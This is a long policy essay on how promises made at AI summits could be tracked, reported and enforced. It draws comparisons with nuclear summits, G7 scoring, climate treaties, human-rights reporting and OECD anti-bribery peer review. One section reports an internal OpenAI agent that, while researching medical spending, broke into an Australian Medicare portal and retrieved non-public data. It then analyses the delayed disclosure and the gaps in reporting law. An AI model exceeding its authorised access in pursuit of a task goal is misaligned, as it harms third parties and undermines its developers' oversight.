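The leaders ended the summit series in 2016, partly because they were tired of it. They left action plans for five international bodies, including the IAEA and Interpol, and a Contact Group of senior officials to continue the work. Laura Holgate, formerly the chief American negotiator, wrote in a 2018 report by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten their leaders' pledges. The Contact Group became dormant during the pandemic. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase 2026) reports that in 2024 ministers at the IAEA's nuclear security conference failed for the first time to agree on a declaration.

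Fifteen countries eliminated their civilian stocks of weapons-usable material during the summit years, by Neakrase's count, and only two countries have given up their weapons-usable material since. In *The 2020 NTI Nuclear Security Index*, a regular ranking of countries' nuclear security, Holgate (2020) found that progress had slowed sharply after 2018 and suggested that the end of the summits was one reason.

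That is plausible but hard to prove. By 2018 only 22 countries still had such material, including the nuclear-armed states, which were never going to give it up, so progress was likely to slow once the easier cases were finished. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine then took up diplomats' time. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026) records the largest fall ever for any country, that of the United States, and attributes it chiefly to the American nuclear regulator's loss of independence. Regular summits of heads of government might not have prevented that.

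The amended treaty has lasted better than the bodies set up to replace the summits. It required a review conference after five years and lets a majority of its parties request more. The first took place in 2022, weeks after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the parties still agreed on a document by consensus. The next is due in 2027. Pledges that stayed outside national law have done worse. According to the 2026 index, most governments that promised to secure radioactive sources, such as those in hospitals, have still not written that promise into law.

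### G7 compliance scores

The G7 has met every year since the 1970s, so it provides a much longer record of how leaders follow through on summit commitments. The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, has scored that record annually since 1996.

The group first lists every commitment in the documents that leaders issue. It then picks the ones it considers most important, gathers public evidence of what each member did, and gives the member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. It averages the scores and converts them into a percentage:

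percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

G7 leaders made 148 commitments at their 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of them for the seven countries and the EU. The average compliance score was +0.61, or 80%. The four previous summits scored between 90% and 96%. An older study by George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels, described in Kirton and Cormier (2015), examined 209 economic and energy promises from 1975 to 1989 and put compliance at 66%.

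These percentages make compliance look better than it is. A member that has only started work on every commitment scores 50%, which many readers would take to mean that it had kept half of them. The 20 commitments were also deliberately selected, so their average cannot be generalized to the other 128.

Easy promises raise the scores further. The G7 Research Group counts a promise as a commitment even if it contains no measures, targets or timetable. All eight members received full marks in 2025 for promoting investment in quantum technology and for being "determined to enhance border management". A rich country would find it hard to fail at either. The lowest score, 31%, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with a set of minimum criteria. No member got full marks for that promise, which called for a specific document whose existence could be checked.

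If leaders made ten promises like the roadmap and ten like the one on quantum investment, average compliance would be about 66%. Replacing five of the hard promises with easy ones would raise it to about 83% without any government behaving better. Dobson (2026), in *G7 France*, found a similar pattern in development policy, where high compliance consistently came from actions that required little of leaders and were within their direct control.

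Two of the 20 commitments in the 2025 assessment mentioned AI. One was about helping small businesses adopt it and the other about using it in energy systems, and both scored 88%. Neither concerned the safety of frontier models, so a government could score well on AI in the best-known assessment of G7 commitments without doing anything about the risks discussed at Bletchley.

### From Kyoto to the Paris Agreement

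Climate negotiators have tried both fixed legal targets and voluntary pledges with regular review. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions limits for industrialised countries that together amounted to a cut of about 5% from 1990 levels, averaged over 2008 to 2012. It set none for developing countries, including China. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 in the summer of 1997 against joining any such deal, and the US never ratified the protocol.

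Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first period had legally complied, although Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, writes that many countries fell short of their targets. Nine of the 36 complied only by using the protocol's system of emissions credits, and the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc had made several of the targets very easy to meet. Full compliance had little effect on global emissions, which kept rising because the protocol did not limit the countries responsible for most of the growth.

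Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country writes its own pledge. It must submit a new one every five years, and each pledge is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. Countries report on their progress every two years. A "global stocktake", first completed in 2023, compares their combined effort with the agreement's temperature goals before the next round of pledges. Countries are legally required to submit pledges and report on them, but not to meet their targets.

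In its 2024 *Emissions Gap Report*, the UN Environment Programme projected that annual emissions in 2030 would be about 57 billion tonnes under existing policies. They would be about 55 billion if governments kept their unconditional pledges, and about 51 billion if they also kept the pledges that depend on foreign aid or other conditions. Emissions would have to fall to roughly 41 billion to be on a path likely to keep warming below 2°C.

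Governments were on course to miss their unconditional pledges by about 2 billion tonnes, but even if they had met them in full, they would have fallen about 14 billion tonnes short of what was needed. A review that checks only whether each country kept its promise would overlook the larger gap, which is why the stocktake adds up the pledges.

The Paris Agreement's cycle of pledges and reviews has probably done some good. When governments adopted the agreement, projections of warming this century were 3 to 3.5°C. UNEP's 2025 report projected 2.8°C under current policies, and 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments carried out their pledges. Cheaper solar panels and batteries account for part of that improvement. However, only 13 of 195 parties submitted their latest pledges by the February 2025 deadline, and in January 2026 the US left the agreement for the second time.

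### What happened to the Seoul promises

The AI summits have been held less regularly than any of these. A host has so far volunteered or been found in time for each summit, and the intervals have ranged from six months to a year. Switzerland is due to host the summit after New Delhi, in Geneva in 2027.

| | Nuclear summits | G7 | Paris Agreement | AI summits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Every two years, ended 2016 | Every year | Yearly conference; new pledges every five years | Irregular; no agreed rotation of hosts |
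| Main kind of pledge | Each country's own | Mostly collective | Each country's own | Collective statements; separate company promises |
| Progress reports | Voluntary, but nearly universal | No regular report on every promise | Every two years, by treaty | None required |
| Who keeps the record | Mainly NGOs | University researchers | UN climate secretariat | Mainly NGOs |

The AI summits have come close to the full sequence only once. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris. This was a specific promise with a deadline, and anyone could check whether the companies had kept it.

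Nine of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework by the time the Paris summit closed on 11 February 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. xAI had published a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took about six. Magic and Nvidia, which joined after Seoul, had published theirs by that spring. The signatories that missed the date, including Samsung, Zhipu and Mistral, the host country's leading developer, faced no formal consequence.

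The timing is the best evidence that the summit mattered. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published their frameworks in the first days of February 2025, and xAI published a draft. Companies that were going to publish anyway would be unlikely to cluster like that, though a few might have delayed an announcement to get more attention. The deadline affected the date of publication more clearly than the content, since each company decided for itself what its framework should require.

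Progress stopped after the deadline. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in March 2025, including xAI. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed twelve that December. Any new frameworks since then are weak evidence that the Seoul commitments work, because the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 now call for them too.

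The Seoul text did not assign anyone to keep a public record of compliance, so METR and other outside groups kept one. They could see whether a document existed, but they had no right to inspect a company's tests or ask whether its staff followed the document.

### How the agenda changed

The titles of the four summits suggest that their focus moved away from safety. Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit, South Korea an AI Seoul Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit.

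The Seoul summit had already added innovation and inclusion to Bletchley's subject of safety. France went further, with separate tracks on topics such as culture and the future of work. Perlo describes discussions in Paris that ranged from AI's demand for energy and water to tools for less widely spoken languages. India organised its February 2026 summit around seven themes, including safe and trusted AI. More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorsed the resulting declaration. Developers made new voluntary commitments in New Delhi, but these were about testing models in more languages and sharing statistics on how people use AI.

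There were decent reasons for the change. Most countries have no frontier developer, and their governments care more about access to AI and its effect on jobs than about a foreign company's internal thresholds. A summit that ignored those concerns would attract few of these governments. But the change weakened follow-up on earlier promises. The statement from the 2025 Paris summit noted the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul but did not record which companies had kept them.

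Something similar happened to the ministers' promise in Seoul to work on shared thresholds for severe risk. They had meant to make progress before the Paris summit, but the summit produced no such thresholds, and the Paris Declaration of November 2026 contains none either. An outside group can at least name a company that misses a deadline, but if governments drop a task, only another government can easily put it back on the agenda.

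The G7 has had the same difficulty with its AI work. Its members updated the reporting system for the Hiroshima code in May 2026, but the texts their leaders adopted in Évian a month later did not mention it, as Tanner and colleagues point out.

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is one part of the Bletchley summit that survived the changes of host. An interim version appeared for the Seoul summit, and full versions appeared before the Paris and New Delhi summits. The report had its own staff and a mandate that ran beyond a single summit. It reviews the science but does not assess whether governments and companies have kept their promises.

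### A secretariat, a standing agenda and a tracker

A month before the 2025 Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed ways to make the series more stable. A small permanent team would keep the records, and each host would add its own staff. The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a troika. Members would choose hosts two years ahead. Technical experts and ministers would meet between summits to track progress on earlier commitments.

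The group also wanted to split the agenda into two tracks. About sixteen leading AI powers, including the US, China, the EU and India, would deal with the governance of advanced AI on one track. A wider group would discuss AI in the public interest on the other, with the host setting the topics. France and India could then have held the broader discussions they wanted without giving up the follow-up to Seoul.

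Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is political will. Hosts put in effort because they can shape the event, and leaders come because the host has staked its prestige on it. Heavy bureaucracy could weaken both motives. Velasco and colleagues therefore leave each host with final authority over what its summit produces.

That concession is a serious weakness, because if the next host has no interest in frontier safety, it can accept the secretariat's report on old promises and never discuss it. A better rule would let hosts set the whole agenda except for one session, perhaps half a day long, in which governments and companies answer publicly for their previous pledges.

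The proposal would also let leading companies join the advanced AI track as participants or observers. Two of the memo's many contributors work for Google DeepMind. Companies have information that governments need, but a company should not help decide whether it has kept its own promise. It could supply evidence and reply to the findings, as countries do in a Basel assessment.

**A public tracker** of commitments would be the easiest improvement, and anyone could run one without a summit's approval. Each entry would name the company or government responsible, the deadline, and the evidence that would show the commitment had been met. For a promise to support outside testing, the evidence might be a list of models with the dates of their tests and releases. The repository of evaluation results planned under the Paris Declaration could hold some of this material.

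As the G7 shows, such a tracker could give governments and companies a reason to promise less, because they would expect a public score. It should therefore rate how demanding a pledge is separately from whether anyone has kept it, and never combine the two ratings into one percentage. It should also record promises that disappear from later texts, as the thresholds did.

Unlike an NGO, an official secretariat could write to a government and expect an answer. The Nuclear Security Summits managed well without a secretariat while leaders kept meeting. Follow-up became much harder after the last summit in 2016, when the sherpas, the officials who had prepared the summits, moved on and NGOs could no longer ask what a country would announce at the next one.

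### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN already has a recurring meeting on AI governance, the Global Dialogue. All 193 member states could take part in the first, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The second is due in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the Dialogue. The Dialogue's current mandate covers no later meetings, so it may end there.

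Its great strength is that its members include countries that were never invited to Bletchley, so a review there would look less like rich countries assessing themselves. But governments taking part in the consultations ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in a later discussion found the Geneva meeting abstract and its next steps unclear.

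The organisers of the nuclear summits avoided this format. Laura Holgate recalls that they thought a meeting of almost 200 leaders would be too unwieldy to make progress, so they invited a varied group of about 50. The US also sent only working-level officials to Geneva, so the pressure that leaders put on each other, which drives a summit, did not apply to the country with the most frontier developers.

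The UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 members and a three-year mandate, seems poorly suited to reviewing whether governments have kept their commitments. Its co-chairs have declined to make policy recommendations because they fear politicising its evidence, and judging whether the United States or China had kept a promise would be at least as political. The panel plans a brief on how effective different governance instruments are, which could help governments decide which promises are worth making.

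The Dialogue may have few specific promises to review. Secretary-General António Guterres announced several initiatives in Geneva, including a pledge on child safety and an initiative on environmental transparency. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that keeping up momentum on them will be a key task for the next secretary-general. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, less than five months before the New York meeting.

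A modest role for the UN seems more realistic. It could publish the reports that governments and companies submit and let every country question them in New York, while a smaller group does the detailed review. The General Assembly would have to extend the Dialogue's mandate for this to continue after 2027.

### Annual meetings and faster models

The UN panel found that AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows about three- to eightfold in the year between two summits. A developer could train a model, use it internally, release it and replace it before leaders met again. If summits took place every six months, capacity would still grow about two- to threefold between them.

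An annual summit is therefore a poor place to decide whether a particular model is safe. It is much better suited to slower questions, such as whether a government has passed the law it promised or given its testing institute enough staff. Even a year is rather short for a parliament to act, as the EU's slow ratification of the Council of Europe's convention suggests.

The promises should be written with later summits in mind. If companies pledged at Geneva in 2027 to have named models tested by the following summit, most of those models would probably be out of date by then. A pledge to have every frontier model independently tested before its first internal use would also cover models not yet planned. At the next summit, each company could list all the models it had started using that year, with the date of each test, and explain any missed tests.

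Some matters are too urgent to wait for the next summit. Officials could agree to meet within days of a serious incident, or when a test shows that a model has crossed an agreed capability threshold, as the Call for Control suggested in September. At the next summit, leaders could check whether those meetings took place and what governments did afterwards. That would be too late to stop a dangerous release, but leaders could ask in public why officials had not acted in time.

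## Reporting duties and peer review

Summits stop when leaders lose interest, as the nuclear security summits did in 2016. A treaty can keep up pressure for longer by requiring every government to report in writing at fixed intervals. Many international agreements depend mainly on such reports, as Simmons and Creamer note in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019). But a government that breaks its promises may not report this honestly, or may not report at all.

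### How a reporting cycle works

The UN Convention against Torture has a full cycle of reporting, review and follow-up. A government must report within a year of joining and every four years after that. Common guidelines set out what each report should cover, so that a government cannot write only about its successes. Ten independent experts read the report, compare it with submissions from campaign groups, and question the country's officials in a public session in Geneva. The experts then publish their findings and ask the government to report back within a year on a few urgent recommendations.

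Each step makes up for a weakness in the others. Reports written without a template are hard to compare, which is partly why outside groups had to do so much of the tracking for the nuclear summits. If nobody can question the answers, officials can be vague without consequence. Without a follow-up round, a government can accept every criticism and then ignore it.

Under the torture convention, experts serving in a personal capacity review countries' reports. In a peer review, other governments do this. They can be more lenient because they will be reviewed too, but they may also have a strong interest in whether the country under review is meeting its commitments.

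Writing a report can change how a government works before anyone reads it. A justice ministry that has to state how many prisoners complained of abuse must first collect the figures, and may discover a problem. The published report gives opposition politicians, journalists and campaigners an official statement to compare with what they see. Readers can also compare a country's answers with its neighbours' and see which governments lag behind. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) documented similar mechanisms across several human rights treaties: socialisation of officials, learning and capacity building, domestic mobilisation, and the development of law.

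### Reports on torture

Simmons and Creamer collected data on the reports governments submitted under the torture convention and compared them with how widespread torture was in each country. They found that reporting was associated with less torture. They also found signs of domestic pressure that could explain this. Civil-society groups wrote "shadow" reports to rival the official ones, newspapers covered the reviews, and legislators took up the subject.

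A government that already wants to end torture will probably both report and improve, so the association might exist even if reports did nothing. This objection is serious because Creamer and Simmons themselves found in 2015 that a government's commitment to human rights and its administrative capacity strongly influenced whether it reported, as did the reporting habits of neighbouring countries. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, but they have no data on how determined ministers are to end torture. The evidence about newspapers and legislators helps because it identifies steps by which a report could itself have had an effect. That evidence is still much weaker than an experiment would provide, so the case for self-reporting rests on a plausible association.

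Many governments also report late. In 2012 Navi Pillay, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, found that only 16% of the reports due to UN human rights committees in 2010 and 2011 had arrived on time. About a third had arrived within a year of the deadline. The committees had such a backlog that they could not have coped if every government had reported on time. Negotiators tend to forget that a duty to report therefore needs a budget for reading the reports.

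### Peer review of anti-bribery laws

The strongest evidence on peer review comes from a convention against bribing foreign officials, which the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, agreed in 1997. It requires each state to make such bribery a crime under its own law, even when a company pays the bribe abroad. A treaty on frontier AI would also have to bind states in order to change what companies do.

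Governments have reviewed each other's performance in phases. Phase 1 compared the wording of national laws with the convention, and Phase 2 examined whether governments were applying those laws properly. In Phase 3, from 2010 to 2015, reviewers visited countries and asked how the authorities had dealt with cases involving named companies. A state could not block the report about it. Australia's report was scathing. Police had received 28 referrals about foreign bribery, and only one case had led to prosecutions.

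Jensen and Malesky (2017), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, tested whether Phase 3 changed what companies did in Vietnam, where firms from member and non-member countries compete. They expected companies to lie about bribery, especially those that had become more likely to be prosecuted at home. Their data supported this, as the share of firms from member countries that refused to answer a direct question about bribes rose from about 26% to 33% after Phase 3 began.

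They therefore used a list experiment, in an annual survey with 10,064 responses from foreign firms over seven years. Each firm saw a list of ways to speed up its business registration, such as hiring a local law firm, and stated only how many of them it had used. A random half of the firms saw one extra item, paying an "informal charge". No individual answer reveals a bribe, but the difference between the two averages does:

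share of firms that paid = 1.882 − 1.629 = 0.253, or about 25%

Jensen and Malesky then compared firms that registered before 2010 with firms that registered later. Among firms from member countries, the share that paid fell from about 30% to 22%. Among firms from other countries, it rose from about 21% to 27%. The difference between these two changes is the estimated effect of Phase 3:

(22 − 30) − (27 − 21) = −14 percentage points

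After adjustment for survey year, industry and firm characteristics, the estimate was −19.3 points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of roughly −34 to −5. Most other versions of the model also gave a large fall, but the fall was smaller and statistically insignificant in one that controlled for national income, population and democracy. Jensen and Malesky set that version aside because those controls overlap heavily with membership of the convention.

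The design deals well with the problem of willing states. Rich democracies joined the convention first, and their companies might always have behaved differently, but the study compares only changes over time, so any constant difference between the groups cancels out. The result also held when the researchers kept only four rich Asian investors: two members (Japan and South Korea) and two non-members (Taiwan and Singapore). Taiwan is a particularly useful comparison because its dispute with China largely prevents it from joining international organisations, regardless of its companies' views on bribery.

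The method assumes that, without Phase 3, bribery by members' firms would have risen as much as it did among their competitors. That is doubtful if the convention itself caused part of the competitors' rise. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) formally modelled this possibility in *"Leakage" in International Regulatory Regimes*. If members' firms stop paying, a competitor may find that a bribe buys more. DCID, a development centre at Duke University, notes in its summary of the research that the rise among non-members was large enough to offset the members' fall. In the extreme case where the convention caused the whole rise, its effect on members' firms would be only the 8-point fall, and total bribery might not have changed much.

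The absolute fall in bribery came from firms based in countries that actively prosecuted foreign bribery, such as the United States, Britain and Germany. Among British firms, the estimated share paying bribes dropped from 45% to 24% after Parliament passed the Bribery Act 2010, a law strongly motivated by Britain's duties under the convention. Japan and South Korea hardly investigated anyone, and their firms improved mainly in comparison with competitors whose bribery increased. Jensen and Malesky suggest that fear for their reputation kept such firms from joining the general increase. Peer review without penalties may keep bribery from increasing, but on this evidence, reducing it requires prosecution.

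The order of the phases is useful for AI too. Jensen and Malesky did not expect the first two phases to change companies' conduct much, because those phases examined legal texts and their formal application. A review that only compared AI laws with the Seoul commitments would have the same limitation. Reviewers would also need to ask each government when it learned of actual incidents and what it did about them.

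### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The nearest thing frontier AI has to a common international report is a questionnaire on the G7's Hiroshima code, which the OECD runs. The OECD opened it in February 2025 and published about twenty sets of answers that spring. It has seven parts:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing systems
- reporting publicly on advanced AI systems
- governance within the organisation, including how it handles incidents
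- marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it
- research on safety and on risks to society
- using AI for wider human benefit

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft took part in the first round, along with several large Japanese companies. Meta, xAI, Mistral and the main Chinese developers did not. Some respondents do not build frontier models, so the number of respondents is a poor guide to how much of the industry the questionnaire covers.

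Developers answer the OECD's reporting questionnaire voluntarily. The OECD publishes their answers but does not audit them, and no panel can require a company to explain them. Most of the questions are open-ended, so two developers can each write several pages on how they test for dangerous capabilities without giving any figures that a reader could compare.

Even so, the questionnaire probably does some good inside companies, because someone has to find out who is responsible for incidents before writing the answer. It also gives journalists a dated statement to quote if a company later behaves differently. The cheapest improvement would be for a small team to send each developer ten written questions about its answers and publish the replies, noting which developers did not respond.

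### Disclosures under the frontier AI laws

The laws in the EU and California require reports, but the most revealing ones go to officials. The public has mainly received documents about procedure.

When large developers release a new frontier model in California, they must publish their safety framework and a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. Several companies already did much of this. The law's main addition is a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, whereas a false answer to the Hiroshima questionnaire breaches only a voluntary code.

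The state's emergency office receives incident reports and the summaries of risks from internal use, and the law exempts both from public-records requests. From January 2027 the office must publish an annual overview of incidents, with the details combined and anonymised. Until the first overview appears, outsiders cannot tell from official figures how many incidents, if any, developers have reported.

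In the EU, companies that follow the Code of Practice send their full safety frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office. They promise to publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Act also requires public summaries of training data, but these contain little information about catastrophic risk. New York's law is not yet in force, so it has produced no disclosures.

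There are good reasons to keep incident reports confidential. A report that explains how an agent broke into a system could help somebody repeat the attack, and staff may write more frankly for a regulator than for the public. But complete secrecy removes two of the three ways in which reporting changes conduct, because it deprives domestic critics of evidence and keeps laggards from being exposed. A regulator could keep the technical method secret but publish the date, type and severity of each incident, how long the developer took to report it, and whether the fault has been fixed.

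### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Its task was to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages.

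OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. They did not tell Australia until 10 September, when they emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 am Canberra time. They used an address meant for security tips from the public. They described what the model had done, offered a briefing, and wrote that they had found no evidence that it had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

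Services Australia staff first noticed the email during a routine check the following afternoon. After a weekend, they confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had disclosed the breach too slowly, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026).

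The 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office learning of it divide into three stages:

54 days to find it + 29 days to disclose it + 9 days inside government = 92 days

The split is approximate because OpenAI may have found the breach before 12 August, which would make its delay in disclosing it longer. If OpenAI had been obliged to notify Australia within 72 hours of documenting the breach, the email would have arrived by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier. That deadline would not have shortened the time it took to find the breach.

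### Which duties applied

No existing law clearly required OpenAI to tell the Australian government.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Did it cover the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | EU AI Office | 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches | Doubtful: an internal agent and a victim outside the EU |
| California SB 53 | State emergency office | 15 days | Probably not: no death, injury or catastrophic risk |
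| New York RAISE Act | State financial regulator | 72 hours | No: not yet in force |
| Australia's Cyber Security Act | Australian government | 72 hours after a ransom payment | No: nobody paid a ransom |
| Australia's Privacy Act | Privacy regulator and people affected | As soon as practicable | No sign of it: no personal data known to be involved |

California's law came closest to requiring a report in one sense, because OpenAI is based there and the law covers models used internally. But it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent breaking into a foreign government's server without hurting anyone probably meets neither test. Even if the incident had met one, OpenAI would have reported it to a California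 office that has no duty to notify the Australian government.

The Australian laws have a different gap, in that neither provides for an attacker that is a well-known company with a security team, has a record of what happened and is willing to report it. The *Cyber Security Act 2024* (Australian Government, 2024) requires organisations to report ransomware payments if their turnover is at least A$3 million, a threshold given by the consultancy Protiviti (2025). The Privacy Act puts its duty on the organisation that holds the personal data. Both laws are mainly concerned with victims, on the assumption that the attacker is a criminal who will not report anything.

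The Paris Declaration would have added very little. OpenAI signed it on 9 November, nearly five months after the breach, and Australia is not on any of the published lists of signatories. If both had signed a year earlier, the breach would have fitted the category of "serious cyber and AI control incidents" fairly well. The Government of the Netherlands' copy also mentions "precursor signals of serious harm", which would cover the breach if it did not count as "serious". But the signatories only recognise the value of sharing such information in a timely way. OpenAI could have argued that an email 29 days after it had documented the breach was timely, and Australia would have had no agreed deadline to cite in response.

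The planned common classification of incidents could have made more difference. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C), found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but it also criticised the government's handling. Officials had good procedures for malicious hacking but were unsure whether this incident was anything new, so they did not consider its wider implications early. A notice with an agreed label such as "agent acted outside its task, foreign government system" would have been harder to treat as a routine software flaw.

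### A better trigger for incident reports

Public health has a tested way of deciding which events to report across borders. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states, a government must assess a worrying event within 48 hours of learning of it. Officials consider whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread internationally, and whether there is a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours.

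A similar test would suit AI better than California's because it can catch an event that has not yet hurt anyone. The Medicare breach was probably not serious in its direct effects, but it was plainly unusual, as the first of its kind in Australia, and it crossed a border. Those two yeses would have been enough to require notification. Governments sometimes hesitate to notify the WHO because other countries may respond with travel bans, and a developer would have comparable worries about customers and share prices. A quick, confidential first notice followed by a fuller report would reduce those worries.

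If the reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, as it does in California, a company can avoid reporting by not searching its records. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to search old runs, and heavy penalties for what companies find this way could discourage them from looking. A law could avoid both problems by making searches compulsory, for example by requiring developers to review the activity of agents with internet access within a week. Penalties would then fall mainly on companies that fail to search or report, and would be light for those that find a problem and disclose it promptly.

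Australia's government is moving towards a duty of this kind. PM&C's review recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reports with deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that on 10 November the government announced plans for mandatory reporting of AI breaches and a new regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that ministers want "significant penalties". They intend to introduce the legislation in 2027.

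The new law could close the gap this case exposed by requiring any developer that offers its models in Australia to report directly to the Australian government. That approach would not help countries too small to make such demands of OpenAI. Those countries would benefit if the governments where developers are based committed to collecting incident reports under national law and passing them to any state whose systems are affected. Peer reviewers could then check whether governments kept that commitment, as in Phase 3, by choosing a known incident and asking what day each government learned of it.

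## Detecting and penalising breaches by states

Peer reviewers may find that a government never passed the AI law it promised, or withheld an incident report for weeks. Other governments can then help it comply or penalise it, for example by restricting trade. The better response depends on why the government broke its commitment, and scholars of international law and politics have argued since the early 1990s about why states break their commitments.

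### Lack of capacity or lack of will

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states seldom break treaties on purpose. Governments negotiate treaties at length, so the terms usually serve their interests. Officials then tend to follow the rules because reconsidering them each time would take too much work. When a state falls short, the usual reasons are that the wording is unclear, the government lacks the means to comply, or the necessary social and economic changes take years. Sanctions are costly and of doubtful value against such problems, so other governments do better to clarify the rules, offer money and expertise, and make every state's conduct more visible.

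Chayes and Chayes treat states' tendency to comply as a working assumption and do not claim to have proved it. They prefer this assumption because it draws attention to remedies other than sanctions. They doubt that anyone could measure how often states comply in general, since it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

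Chayes and Chayes describe a problem with unclear wording that could easily recur with AI. A treaty between the US and the Soviet Union banned tests of "components" of space-based missile defences. The Reagan administration wanted to develop such defences, so the Defense Department set up a legal unit to check every planned test against internal rules. The unit usually concluded that the device was too weak to count as a component. The rules were secret, and Chayes and Chayes doubt that the US would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. A government could likewise use secret criteria to certify that a military AI model falls outside a treaty.

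Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states mostly comply with treaties, but argue that governments avoid promises they expect to break. They compare governments to school orchestras that cut their rehearsals by 75% and make no more mistakes at concerts than orchestras in another district. A school board member who counts the mistakes concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

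Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In a deeper treaty, a state can gain more by cheating while the others comply, so the penalty for cheating has to be heavier.

### A payoff example

Suppose two governments are considering two AI treaties. Under the shallow one, they publish the names of the safety tests their developers run. Under the deep one, neither lets a developer train a model above a certain size until foreign inspectors have checked its safeguards. The table gives invented yearly payoffs, where having no treaty is worth zero.

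| | Shallow treaty | Deep treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 2 each | 10 each |
| One cheats | 3 for the cheat, −1 for the other | 30 for the cheat, −20 for the other |
| Cheat's extra gain | 1 | 20 |

The only penalty is that the victim suspends the treaty, after which both sides get zero. To deter cheating, the suspension must cost the cheat more than it gained:

years of suspension > years of undetected cheating × extra gain per year ÷ yearly benefit of the treaty

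If the victim discovers the cheating after one year, a suspension of just over six months (1 × 1 ÷ 2 years) protects the shallow treaty. The deep treaty needs a suspension of more than two years (1 × 20 ÷ 10), although it is worth five times as much to both sides. If discovery takes three years, the deep treaty needs a suspension of more than six years.

Governments also care less about distant losses, which limits how much even a very long suspension can deter them. Downs and colleagues allow for this in a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts those tariffs by 5% needs a punishment lasting two periods. Even permanent punishment can sustain a cut of at most about 37%, so no threat of this kind could make the two countries abolish their tariffs.

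AI commitments may be even harder to enforce. A country that cheats on tariffs gains some money each year, but one that secretly trains a model for three years might gain a lasting lead. Suspending the treaty would then be a weak threat. For commitments of this kind, detecting cheating early matters more than punishing it heavily.

History partly supports Downs and colleagues. Under the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%. Japan's navy would have known the ship's size, so neither unclear wording nor lack of capacity explains the discrepancy. In trade, governments strengthened penalties as they made deeper commitments. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over in 1995,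 retaliation goes ahead unless every member objects.

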